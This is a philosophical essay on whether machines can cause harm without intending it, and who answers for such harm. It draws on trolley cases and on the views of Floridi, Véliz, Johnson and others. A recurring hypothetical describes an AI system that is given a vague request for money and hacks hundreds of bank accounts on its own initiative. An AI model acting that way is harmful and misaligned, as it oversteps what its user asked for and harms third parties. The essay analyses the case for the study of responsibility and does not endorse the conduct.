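# Can machines cause harm without intending it? Unforeseen consequences and trolley cases for artificial moral agents

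## Causing, intending and foreseeing harm

Moral judgments about harm normally depend on what a person caused, what he intended and what he could have foreseen. Someone who hurts a stranger by accident, or because every available option would have hurt somebody, is judged differently from someone who meant to do it. These criteria are harder to apply to a machine that acts on its own. A software agent can carry out a vague instruction in ways its user never imagined, and a robot can face a situation in which people will die whatever it does. It isn't obvious that such a machine intends or knows anything, and the people around it may have neither wanted nor foreseen the harm.

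Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, is responsible when a machine causes harm. Some treat the machine itself as accountable. Others hold that only people can be accountable for what machines do, and still others that nobody can be accountable for certain harms. All of them take their concepts from the ethics of human action, so this section considers the human case first.

### Causal responsibility, moral responsibility and accountability

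John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing still, and she falls and breaks an arm. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Small changes to it show the differences between ideas that people often conflate when they talk about "responsibility".

John is *causally responsible* for the broken arm because he made a difference to whether it happened, whatever he knew or wanted. Whether he is *morally responsible*, meaning a fitting target of praise or blame for it, is a separate question. If John is three years old, he still caused the fall, but hardly anyone would blame him. Adults can be in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives a standard case, in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no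 reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is to blame.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a further notion in 2004. They call an agent *accountable* if it is the identifiable source of a good or evil act, whether or not it has a mind or deserves blame. This technical sense differs from everyday English, in which "accountable" and "responsible" are near synonyms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), they compare artificial agents with dogs. Suppose a dog jumps up at the gym wall and hits the button. Mary's friends won't think the dog wicked, but they can identify it as the source of the harm, and they can train it or keep it away from the wall. A power surge that started the treadmill would also have caused the fall, but it couldn't be trained.

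### When people deserve blame

Philosophers usually put two conditions on blame: the person must have had enough control over the action and must have been aware of enough at the time. John fails the control condition if somebody shoves him against the button. The knowledge condition has more parts. John may need to be aware of

- what he is doing, under the right description (starting a treadmill with Mary on it, not just pressing a button);
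- the fact that it is wrong, or at least the features that make it wrong;
- what may come of it;
- something else that he could do instead.

Critics have disputed every item. On consequences, some philosophers require John to have believed that Mary in particular might break an arm, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. Most writers speak of "reasonable foreseeability", which concerns what John could have worked out rather than what he actually thought. The awareness also doesn't have to be knowledge in the strict sense. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagines a man called Dorfman, who poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman correctly believed that he had bought real arsenic, but he had no good grounds for that belief, so he didn't know it. He is still as much to blame as if he had known.

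Many familiar excuses work by showing that one of these conditions failed. If John trips and his elbow hits the button, he never chose to press it, and Mary has little to resent. P. F. Strawson built a theory of responsibility on this kind of contrast in his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". He pointed out that people react differently to the same injury when it is an accident than when it comes from malice or "contemptuous disregard", because they respond to the attitude behind the injury as well as to the injury itself. Ignorance can also be an excuse. If John mistakes the button for a light switch, he chooses to press it but doesn't choose to start a treadmill.

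Necessity is a different kind of defence. Suppose someone has fired a gun at Mary, and John presses a button that he knows will make her fall out of the bullet's path. An excuse removes blame for a wrong act, but John does the right thing, so strictly he has a justification. A person who acts under threat or has no real alternative is closer to having a true excuse, because the act may still be bad but people tend not to blame someone who had no choice.

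Most philosophers think that ignorance excuses a person only partly, or not at all, when the person is to blame for being ignorant. John would be to blame if there were a sign above the button, "Caution: activates treadmill", and he did not bother to read it. This kind of ignorance is central to *negligence*, in which a person does not foresee a harm but should have. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, describes an overworked surgeon who carelessly gives five patients a chemical that destroys their organs. Thomson writes that if they die, the surgeon will have killed them, although he wished them no harm.

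Michael Zimmerman and others offer a serious argument against blaming John for the unread sign. They argue that ignoring a sign is an act or omission like any other, so John is to blame for it only if he was aware at the time that he was doing wrong. If he wasn't, any blame must trace back to an earlier lapse, and the same test applies to that one. On this view, John is to blame for unwitting harm only if he knowingly did wrong at some earlier point, and far fewer people deserve blame than we ordinarily think. Critics reply that the test is too strict, at least if it demands conscious awareness. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy even though he wasn't thinking of the allergy at the time. The dispute matters for machines because careless engineering is probably more like the babysitter's lapse than like knowing wrongdoing.

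What counts as negligence also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing describes a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself, onto the internet when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today, but it is less clear that he was negligent at the time.

*Recklessness* is worse than negligence because the reckless person sees the danger and goes ahead anyway. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, recalls merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. The deaths were not part of their plan, but Foot still counts the merchants as murderers. They went beyond recklessness, since they knew the oil was poisonous, not merely that it might be. Still, the case shows that lack of intent is a weak excuse for someone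 who foresaw the harm and had no good reason to cause it.

### What an artificial moral agent is

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine that acts without step-by-step human direction and whose acts people can judge by moral standards. The definition leaves open whether anyone can rightly blame the machine.

Many philosophers dislike the term "artificial moral agent". In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) describes the standard conception, on which a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, is expected to act accordingly, and is morally responsible for what it does. Only rational adult humans meet this standard, so calling a robot a moral agent seems to imply that it can deserve blame. Other writers deliberately use the term more broadly. Bruno Latour counted even a speed bump as an agent, because it enforces a speed limit much as a police officer would, while Floridi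 and Sanders extend the term only to systems with some autonomy. Brey thinks this broader use hides what separates people from artifacts, and he prefers to call artifacts "moral factors". The dispute is partly about words, but critics such as Deborah Johnson also worry that talk of machine agents draws attention away from the people who build and use the machines.

### Three kinds of unintended harm

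In Foot's strict sense, a person intends a harm if it is either his goal or a *means*, something he brings about because it helps him reach the goal. A *side effect* is an outcome that is neither. Foot compares her oil merchants with unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create orders for graves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths. Foot sees no need to think the merchants any less wicked, but the distinction matters in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm foreseen as a side effect can be permissible even where it would be impermissible to intend the same harm as a goal or means.

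An *unforeseen side effect* is a harm the agent did not foresee, whether or not he should have. John's mistake about the light switch led to one. With a *foreseen side effect*, the agent expects the harm and acts anyway. Acting this way need not be wicked. Foot gives the example of a country that raises its level of education even though it expects, based on statistics, that suicides will also rise.

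In a *forced choice*, every option, including doing nothing, leaves someone harmed. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle describe a self-driving car that detects a pedestrian too late to stop because a parked truck blocked its sensors. If the car swerves right, it will bounce off the parked cars and probably kill the pedestrian anyway, and if it swerves left, it may hit oncoming traffic.

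Forced choices overlap with the other categories. The harm is often a foreseen side effect, but it can also be a means, as when an agent uses one person's death to save several others, though it would much prefer that nobody died. Harm used as a means is unintended only in the loose sense that nobody wanted it for its own sake.

### The trolley cases

A *trolley case* is a thought experiment in which some people will die unless one other person is sacrificed. Philosophers vary the details to see whether their verdicts change.

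In Foot's 1967 version, the driver of a runaway tram can only choose between two narrow tracks, with five workmen on one and one on the other. Foot compares the driver with a judge. Rioters will kill five hostages unless the judge finds the culprit in a certain crime, and he can satisfy them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases set one life against five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, and most are appalled at the judge. One difference is that the judge needs his victim to die. If the man on the track survived by clinging to the side of the tunnel, the driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar.

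Foot did not think this settled the matter. She argued instead that the driver will injure people whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few as he can. The judge would injure one man to help others, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

Thomson tested that explanation with a case called *Bystander at the Switch*, in which the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track where one workman stands. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. On Foot's view, as Thomson puts it, killing one is worse than letting five die. That would mean the bystander must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thinks he may throw it.

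In the *footbridge* case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a very large man off a bridge and into its path. Again, one person would die to save five, but everyone Thomson asked rejected pushing him. One plausible explanation is that the person on the footbridge uses the large man to save the five, while the bystander does not need the workman. Thomson tests this by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. The bystander can still save the five, but the person on the footbridge cannot.

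Thomson then challenges this explanation with a *loop* variant, in which the side track curves back towards the five and only the body of the man on it will stop the trolley before it reaches them. In this case the bystander does need the man to be there to save the five. Thomson cannot believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, and she concludes that the bystander may still turn the trolley.

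In 1985 Thomson proposed that two features together make the bystander's act permissible. He turns an existing threat from more people onto fewer, and the means he uses do not themselves violate anyone's rights. Moving a trolley from one track to another violates nobody's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. Thomson also suspected that the bystander wrongs the workman, though permissibly, since the workman never volunteered his life. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* reports that she later stopped thinking she had been right to reject Foot's solution, and holds that her later position is mistaken.

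### Two stories about machines

The first story comes from an experiment by Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a powerful AI system with millions of users, asks it to "generate money quickly". He does not mention banks or ask for anything illegal. The system compares several options on its own and chooses breaking into bank accounts as the best one. It hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

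For Brown, the theft was an unforeseen side effect of asking for money, though a more careful user might have seen some risk in such an open-ended order. For the AI system, if it makes sense to speak of its aims at all, breaking into the accounts was the means of getting the money rather than a side effect.

In the second story, a repair robot in a coal mine is inspecting a rail switch when it detects a train that has lost its brakes and steering. The train will crash into a massive wall and kill the four miners aboard unless the robot diverts it onto a side track. Diverting it would save the four but kill a single miner working on that track, who is wearing a headset to block the noise of his power tool.

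Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, devised the story for an experiment comparing the robot with a human repairman. The robot resembles Thomson's bystander in that it is not driving the train, but checking the switch is its job, while the bystander just happens to be walking past.

In the first version of the story, the single miner's death was meant to be a side effect of diverting the train. Scheutz and Malle reworded it so that hitting him slows the train down. The collision thus becomes the means of saving the four, which makes the story similar to Thomson's loop case.

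## The view that a machine can do evil without a mind

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders hold that a machine can do evil without intending, knowing or feeling anything, a view Floridi calls "mindless morality". It rests on the idea that people can often tell that somebody was badly hurt, and what hurt him, before they know anything about the mind behind the act, or whether there was one.

### Artificial evil

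Philosophers have traditionally divided evils into moral evil, such as war and torture, which comes from people, and natural evil, such as floods and disease, which does not. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics* (2001), Floridi and Sanders argued that some harms fit neither category. In one of their examples, a computer-based monitor restarts during an operation because its software isn't fully compatible with other programs, putting the patient at greater risk. They call this *artificial evil*, and think that calling it a "technical incident" just admits ignorance.

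Floridi and Sanders only partly accept the objection that artificial evil is ordinary human wrongdoing with more complicated tools. They accept it for things like pollution, which depends directly on what people do, but not for robots, software viruses and other artifacts that regulate themselves. They compare the makers of such machines to parents, who may deserve part of the blame for what their child does but don't normally take on the child's guilt. They also point out that some programs make random choices, and a person who gives away a coin is hardly responsible for what somebody else decides by tossing it.

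Floridi and Sanders define an action as evil if it damages the welfare of whoever or whatever it affects "severely and unnecessarily". Agents are evil only in a derivative sense, because of what they do. Floridi and Sanders count data and programs among the possible victims. Many readers will find this hard to accept, but they can reject it and still think that machines do evil to people.

### Levels of abstraction

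Earthquakes damage people severely too, so the theory needs some way to separate agents from other causes of harm. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, do this with the idea of a *level of abstraction*, which is a choice of what to observe about a system and what to ignore. On their account nothing is an agent absolutely. It is an agent at a given level of abstraction if an observer at that level finds these properties:

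- *interactivity*: the system responds to its surroundings and acts on them;
- *autonomy*: it can change its state without an outside stimulus;
- *adaptability*: it can change the rules by which its state changes, as a machine does when it learns.

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) imagines watching various things through a video camera for 30 seconds. A postbox is interactive but not autonomous or adaptable. A pendulum is autonomous, since it keeps moving by itself, but it doesn't interact with anything the camera shows. A human being has all three properties.

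To illustrate adaptability, Floridi uses Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each of the 304 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads that led to the defeat. If it draws or wins, the operator adds more beads of the colours picked during the game. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

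Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn. Over a whole tournament, an observer can see it improve, and at that level it is an agent. But an observer who also sees the beads finds that a fixed rule explains everything, and at that level Menace isn't adaptable and so isn't an agent. Floridi thinks most modern software is like Menace seen from outside, because its users have no access to the code.

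Floridi counts an agent as a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or evil. He imagines two agents in a hospital, one a human and the other a program. Both respond to a patient's condition, make their own decisions and revise their procedures after failures. One kills the patient and the other cures her, but the observer can't tell which is the human. Floridi argues that if the human is a moral agent, the program must be one too.

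He expects critics to reply that the program lacks goals, intentions or freedom. He answers that programs can pursue goals, and that a program that adapts could have acted differently had it chosen differently. He adds that nobody can observe another person's intentions directly either, so people who base their moral judgments only on what they can observe must treat humans and machines alike, at least to begin with.

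### Morality as a threshold

Floridi and Sanders then define good and evil agents by a threshold. People choose a function *f* of the observed variables *x* to measure how badly things are going, and agree on the highest value *T* they will tolerate. The agent is good if *f*(*x*) ≤ *T* at all times. In their 2004 paper, an agent is evil if even one of its actions violates the threshold. This standard is much harsher than the one in their 2001 paper, where an agent was wicked only if most of its actions or intentions were evil.

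One of Floridi's examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature. Its function *f* could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being the staff want for them. For a spam filter, *f* could be the number of emails it sorts wrongly. If *T* is zero, one lost email makes the filter evil, so Floridi suggests tolerating a fixed percentage of mistakes.

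The formula still requires moral judgment. A virus and a useful clean-up program may both delete data, and people have to decide which deletions are bad. Floridi acknowledges that humans use ethical judgment to set the tolerance. He also doubts that anyone could write down all the relevant variables for a human being.

### Accountability and censure

A machine that crosses the threshold is accountable for the harm as its source, but Floridi thinks blaming the machine would be ridiculous. Responsibility also requires the right mental states, and he concedes that present machines don't have them. His human example is Oedipus, who tried hard not to kill his father but killed him anyway. Oedipus was the source of that evil, but Floridi says he wasn't responsible for it.

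Floridi thinks it is useful to hold a machine accountable even if nobody can blame it, because people often have reason to correct an agent they can't blame. Parents, for example, correct small children long before the children are responsible for what they do. He also thinks the search for a guilty human can go wrong, because large teams write software, often with parts from elsewhere, and programs can interact in ways nobody could foresee. If people can identify the machine as the source of the harm, they are less likely to blame somebody just to have a culprit.

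Floridi proposes three kinds of censure for machines in place of punishment. Engineers can monitor and repair the machine, disconnect it from the rest of the network, or delete it without keeping a backup. Antivirus programs already offer similar options when they find an infected file. None of these measures is meant to make the machine suffer.

The right target for censure isn't always obvious. If one copy of a program does harm, its owners might delete only that copy or every copy. Floridi would censure every copy if they can all be expected to behave identically, but he warns that this is far from certain with programs that learn.

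### The bank-account agent

Henry Brown's AI system, which robbed bank accounts when he asked it for money, is a fairly easy case for the theory. Suppose investigators can see the system's messages, its transactions and its behaviour over many tasks, but not its code. At that level of abstraction, it is interactive because it takes Brown's request and changes other people's balances. It is autonomous because it compares several ways of making money and picks one without further instructions.

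Adaptability is harder to establish because the story doesn't say whether the system learns. The system is an agent if it revises its methods after failed attempts, but if it always follows the same rules, it isn't one and, on this theory, can't be accountable for the theft. That seems odd, since the bank's clients lose the same amount either way.

If the system does learn, it is a moral agent, because it can obviously cause harm. A sensible threshold function would be the amount of money it takes without the owners' permission, with a tolerance of zero. The system crosses that threshold when it empties the first account, and it goes on to hack hundreds. It is therefore evil and accountable, though not responsible. The investigators can conclude this without asking whether the system intended the theft or whether Brown could have foreseen it.

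The verdict also has practical consequences. The system has millions of users, and any of them might give it the same vague order. Deleting only the copy that served Brown would do little good if the others would behave the same way. The developers would have to repair every copy or take the whole system offline.

### The mine train

The repair robot in the coal mine is a much harder case. It must either let four miners die or divert the train and kill one. Suppose the threshold function counts deaths and the tolerance is again zero. Under the 2004 paper's definition, an agent's actions make it good or evil. If the robot diverts the train, its action kills a miner, so it is evil. If it leaves the switch alone, it arguably hasn't acted, so it stays good even though four miners die.

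In Floridi's 2013 version, whether an agent is evil depends instead on whether it keeps the observed variables within the tolerance. If the variable is deaths in the mine, the robot counts as evil whatever it does, because at least one person will die. Neither version distinguishes a robot that kills a miner to save four others from one that runs a miner over for no reason.

Since people choose the threshold function, they could choose a better one, such as a count of *avoidable* deaths, meaning the number of people who die minus the smallest number who could have died given the robot's options. Diverting the train would score 1 − 1 = 0 and doing nothing would score 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot would be good if it diverted the train and evil if it didn't. But this function treats the number of deaths as the only thing that matters. A robot that pushed the large man off the footbridge would also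 score zero, and nearly everyone thinks that pushing him is wrong. Another function could forbid pushing, but somebody would first have to work out what is wrong with it. People therefore have to judge a forced choice themselves before they can choose a function that reflects their judgment.

The word "unnecessarily" in the 2001 definition of evil looks more promising, but it is ambiguous here. Killing the single miner was necessary to save the four, so perhaps it wasn't evil. But the robot could have spared him by doing nothing, so in another sense his death was unnecessary. Elsewhere in the paper, Floridi and Sanders write of harm that is "morally unjustified", but we can only apply that phrase correctly if we already know which harms are justified.

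Floridi says it would be unfair to hold an agent responsible if it had no alternative. But this excuses the agent only from responsibility, which he doesn't think machines have in the first place. A robot that nobody can blame may still count as evil.

Censure suggests a partial solution. Engineers could reprogram Brown's system to leave other people's accounts alone, but no reprogramming would have let the mine robot save everybody. If no repair could have kept a machine within its threshold, the problem is probably the situation rather than the machine. This test doesn't show which way the robot should have sent the train, but it would at least stop its owners from deleting it merely because someone died.

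Floridi is wary of basing ethics on such dilemmas. He compares them with chess, where a player has often lost the game many moves before checkmate, and he would rather ask how somebody could have prevented the situation. In the mine case, that means looking at whoever maintained the train's brakes and whoever let a man work on the track with a headset over his ears.

### Does the view set the bar too low?

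Floridi's examples suggest that almost anything might qualify as an agent. He counts spam filters, companies and SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations could crack the structure underneath. If the paint is on a bridge, lives may depend on it, so by his definition it would seem to be a moral agent.

The standard account of moral agency requires far more than Floridi's theory of mindless morality, including free choice and consciousness, as Coeckelbergh (2009) notes in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*. It is still the natural rival to Floridi's theory, and Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) consider it when they assess that theory in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*.

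Coeckelbergh thinks that Floridi and Sanders lower the threshold for moral agency and so give up the common intuition that human beings have a special relation to morality. But he finds the standard account unworkable, because nobody can check what goes on in another mind. He proposes that people ascribe *virtual* agency and responsibility to machines to the extent the machines appear human. People already treat their dogs as if they had wills and thoughts, and he sees nothing wrong with this, provided any blame is also only virtual.

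This avoids calling paint a moral agent, but appearance seems a poor guide to which machines need attention. Brown's system has no face or body, yet it does far more damage than a friendly humanoid robot is likely to.

Brey's objection to the term "moral agent" concerns its usefulness. He thinks a good concept should draw attention to important features of things without hiding others that matter just as much. He grants that calling artifacts moral agents meets the first requirement, because it helps people notice how much artifacts influence behaviour. He mainly argues against the view that any artifact, even a knife or a bridge, can be a moral agent, so his criticism is weaker against Floridi and Sanders's narrower claim. Still, he expects even advanced robots that can reason about morality to lack important features of human agents.

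A more technical objection concerns the level at which a machine is described. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of a program from the designer's and considers a machine controlled by a table that it can't modify. The designer can see the table, and at that level the machine is clearly different from a human agent. The paper concludes that such a machine isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

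Floridi has a good reply to part of this. If a machine stops being a moral agent as soon as someone can trace its behaviour to its design, then neuroscientists may one day show that humans aren't moral agents either. But his treatment of Menace implies that a program that counts as an agent while its code is secret might stop being one for anyone who reads the code, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Floridi accepts that people must justify their choice of level of abstraction by their purpose. If the purpose is to find out who could have prevented a harm, the designer's level is surely the better one.

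The theory may also confuse a harmful event with a wrong act. A landslide can kill people, but it doesn't wrong them. Floridi and Sanders can answer that an adaptable machine, unlike a landslide, can learn and be retrained, and that it may repeat its behaviour or improve. This difference justifies treating the machine as more than one event among others, but it doesn't show that the machine has acted wrongly. The mine train case suggests that the threshold alone can't show this either. Floridi asks critics for a better level of abstraction instead of appeals to obscure notions like intentionality. For a forced choice, a better level would have to include at least the agent's alternatives and the justification for each.

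### Designers and faultless responsibility

The comparison with parents seems to excuse designers too easily. When an adult commits a crime, his parents may escape blame because he can be blamed instead. A machine can't be blamed instead of its designer, since Floridi and Sanders themselves deny that it is responsible. Designers also choose much more about their machines than parents choose about their children, and they can test the machines before release. If designers escape blame too, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person or machine can fairly be held responsible.

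Floridi insisted in 2013 that his theory doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. He said engineers are responsible for what they design and how they design it, even if they aren't accountable for what the machine does. His wording is confusing because he also said that nobody can be responsible for something without being accountable for it. The most charitable reading is that the engineers are both accountable and responsible for the design, while the machine is accountable for its later acts. On that reading, the victims of an unforeseen harm would still have nobody to blame unless they could find a fault in the design.

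Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, tries to deal with harms of this kind. He considers networks of people and programs in which each member does something harmless but the combined result is bad. Since nobody intended the result, ordinary ethics tends to imply that nobody is responsible. Floridi proposes to hold responsible everyone who helped cause it, whatever they intended.

Floridi's procedure for assigning responsibility has five steps. People identify the harmful result, find the network that caused it, and treat every member as fully responsible by default. They then correct the outcome and repeat the process until it is acceptable. A member can escape responsibility by showing that he wasn't involved. Floridi takes the idea from artificial neural networks, in which a training program sends information about an error backwards and adjusts the connections that produced it.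 He also draws on *strict liability*, the legal rule that makes someone, such as a nuclear plant operator, liable for damage without proof of fault.

Two Dutch court cases show how this might work. Dutch traffic rules allow at most two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three members of a group fully responsible for breaking the rule, including the two who had been riding legally before the third joined them, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. But in 1931, when a ship moored alongside three others on a river where only three were allowed, the court held only the fourth ship responsible, since the others would have found it much harder to move.

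In the bank-account case, the developers, the company that released the system and Brown would all start out fully responsible. Each did something that might look harmless, such as writing code or typing a vague request. Brown could argue that he resembles one of the first three ships, because he could not easily stop the theft once it had begun. The developers would find that argument harder to make if they could have blocked access to other people's accounts.

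It seems unfair to hold people responsible for harm they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi partly accepts this and says some responsibility is tragic. In other cases, he thinks the unfairness is smaller if everyone knows the rule in advance, because its purpose is to make people careful rather than to punish them. This is more convincing for cyclists, who can see a third rider coming, than for Brown, who couldn't see what the system was about to do. Floridi also admits the rule could make people too cautious, and that they may need insurance or other incentives to keep taking reasonable risks.

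Programs can also be members of these networks, as long as they interact, regulate themselves and learn. They would then be fully responsible by default, although Floridi had earlier thought it ridiculous to blame a program. The two positions are consistent only if a program's "responsibility" means little more than being open to correction. The cyclists could pay a fine and watch out for company on their next ride, but a program could only change its future behaviour, so people would have to pay any compensation to the bank's clients.

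## The view that only people answer for what machines do

If a program robs a bank, only people can apologise to the clients or pay them back. Many philosophers conclude that only people were responsible for the robbery. A person is *answerable* for a harm if others can rightly ask him to give reasons for what happened, and these philosophers think that only people are ever answerable for what a machine does.

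Those who hold that only people answer for what machines do have to explain why nobody can rightly blame the machine, and how people can be responsible for harm they may have neither wanted nor expected.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It complains about the weather without feeling cold. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. She thinks it couldn't, and that the same goes for algorithms, which already do some of the things people do, such as choosing whom to hire, without feeling anything. Her argument is roughly this:

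1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, for example because something would hurt someone.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can understand such reasons and care about them.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms aren't moral agents, and it makes no sense to praise or blame them.

Suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason, because it has never felt pain. Véliz also describes algorithms that find customers for low-quality American colleges by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on adverts for payday loans. A human recruiter might wonder whether it was right to prey on these people, and might resign, but the algorithm can do neither.

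Véliz admits she can't prove the third premise. But she can't prove that rocks feel nothing either, and she thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that machines have feelings.

Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it differently. People now argue with chatbots every day, and the chatbots sometimes change their plans or refuse a request on moral grounds. This doesn't refute her argument, since a zombie would do the same, but her case now depends much more on the second premise.

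That premise is plausible but difficult to establish. Véliz accepts that people can sympathise with kinds of pain they haven't felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. Her main evidence is psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and report what other people think is wrong, but who feel no guilt or sympathy. She follows the philosopher Neil Levy in denying that they are full moral agents. Many people do blame psychopaths, though. Psychopaths also feel at least some pain, so their case suggests that moral agency requires moral emotions, not that it requires pain. Véliz replies that a being with no feelings at all couldn't have moral emotions either, which seems right if emotions are feelings. Critics can still deny that moral agency depends on anything internal. *Do others mind?*, for example, rejects as philosophically unsound the requirement that moral agents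 have internal mental states.

Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, those who design and use them will escape blame and become more reckless. This is a good reason not to let companies use their software to avoid blame, but it doesn't show that the software isn't a moral agent. Two agents can both be to blame for the same act, as when two adults rob a bank together.

Her argument holds up well for people whose character others formed. A woman whose parents raised her to be cruel still knows what pain is like, so she can understand why she shouldn't inflict it. Her upbringing may soften our judgment of her, but it doesn't put her in the same position as an algorithm.

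### Machines with the wrong history

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that machines would be unfit for blame even if they had every capacity that moral agency requires. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, in which autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as its present abilities. In Mele's well-known example, a dean wants a relaxed philosopher, Beth, to work as hard as her colleague Ann, so he has her secretly brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now thinks and works just as Ann does. But unlike Ann, she didn't develop these values herself, so Mele concludes that she isn't autonomous when she acts on them.

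Applied to robots, the argument is:

1. An agent is fit to be held responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. Whether it is autonomous depends partly on how it came to be the way it is.
3. Robots are products of engineering, and this history deprives them of autonomy.
4. So robots aren't fit to be held responsible, whatever they can do.

But nobody chooses their genes or their parents. Thomas Nagel called luck in the kind of person one is *constitutive luck*. If outside influence were enough to destroy autonomy, no human would be autonomous, so the third premise depends on there being some difference between engineering and upbringing.

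Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, suggests that design resembles covert manipulation. A machine may choose its own actions, but its designers have already fixed the beliefs and desires behind those choices. Courtenage argues that companies are different. Their founders also design them for a purpose, but we can still hold them responsible because they make decisions through human members, who bring their own freedom. He concedes that a sufficiently abstract design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible.

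*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) proposes a similar test. Under this test, a system can't deserve praise or blame if outside humans supplied all its rules and any mechanisms that supply new ones. A mousetrap fails. A program that learns from experience changes some of its own rules, but it fails too, because a human wrote the fixed procedure by which it learns. When reviewers asked about human adults, the paper answered that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules.

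This answer comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. A child doesn't design the way she learns any more than a program does. No human designed it for her, and perhaps that matters, since a brainwasher, unlike evolution, has plans for his victim. But some parents have definite plans for their children too. Suppose a man grew up in a strict sect whose leaders decided what he should believe and want, and at forty he cheats an outsider, as they taught him to. Most people would blame him at least somewhat, probably because they think he could have questioned what he had learned. If so, blame depends on the ability to revise one's values, and a machine might one day have that ability too.

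The argument from history is therefore more convincing for a machine built to pursue a narrow goal than for one that spends years forming and revising its own aims. Hakli and Mäkelä would reject the distinction, because they think engineering rules out responsibility in both cases. They also argue that a robot that can't be a moral agent can't share responsibility as a member of a team with humans. On their view, Henry Brown in the bank-account case couldn't say that he was 40 per cent responsible and his AI system the other 60.

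### Moral entities but not moral agents

Deborah Johnson gives a more traditional argument. In Johnson (2006), *Computer systems*, she lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral judgment:

- the agent has internal mental states, including an "intending to act";
- the agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body;
- the internal states cause this outward behaviour;
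- the behaviour has an effect on the world;
- the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson thinks computers can meet all of these except the first. They don't have mental states, and even if we called some of their states mental, they would lack an intending to act, which she thinks arises from freedom. She therefore concludes that computers aren't moral agents.

Johnson illustrates the missing element with two men who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman. Both think she is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her, and there is a gun within reach. Only one of them picks it up and shoots her. Johnson says that only he formed an intending to act, and that the difference comes from the men's freedom.

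But some computers behave unpredictably too. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether their unpredictability is like human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't support her stronger claim that computers can never be moral agents.

The same problem arises with people whose characters were formed by others. If the gunman's violent upbringing explains why he fired, Johnson must say he was still free not to form the intention. She may be right, but nobody can observe this freedom in him or in a computer. Many philosophers think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If they are right, the gunman may be responsible despite his upbringing, but Johnson can no longer exclude computers merely because they behave "from necessity".

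Johnson's more useful claim is that computers, though not moral agents, are *moral entities*. Unlike rocks and rivers, they behave as they do because people made them to. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. It explodes without anyone operating it, and neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded when the child stepped on it. Johnson says that designer, artifact and user act together, and that we should judge all three.

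She says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways of doing so. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it is doing, but this only means they took a risk. The analysis fits Brown and his developers fairly well. It doesn't settle how much responsibility each of them bears, or what happens if the risk was reasonable.

### Collaborators or tools

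Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that many machines are agents of some kind but denies that they act independently. He distinguishes several levels of agency:

- *basic* agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings;
- *principled* agency is doing so within rules;
- *supervised* agency is doing so under an authority who can step in;
- *responsible* agency also requires an ability to understand criticism, and to defend one's actions or change them.

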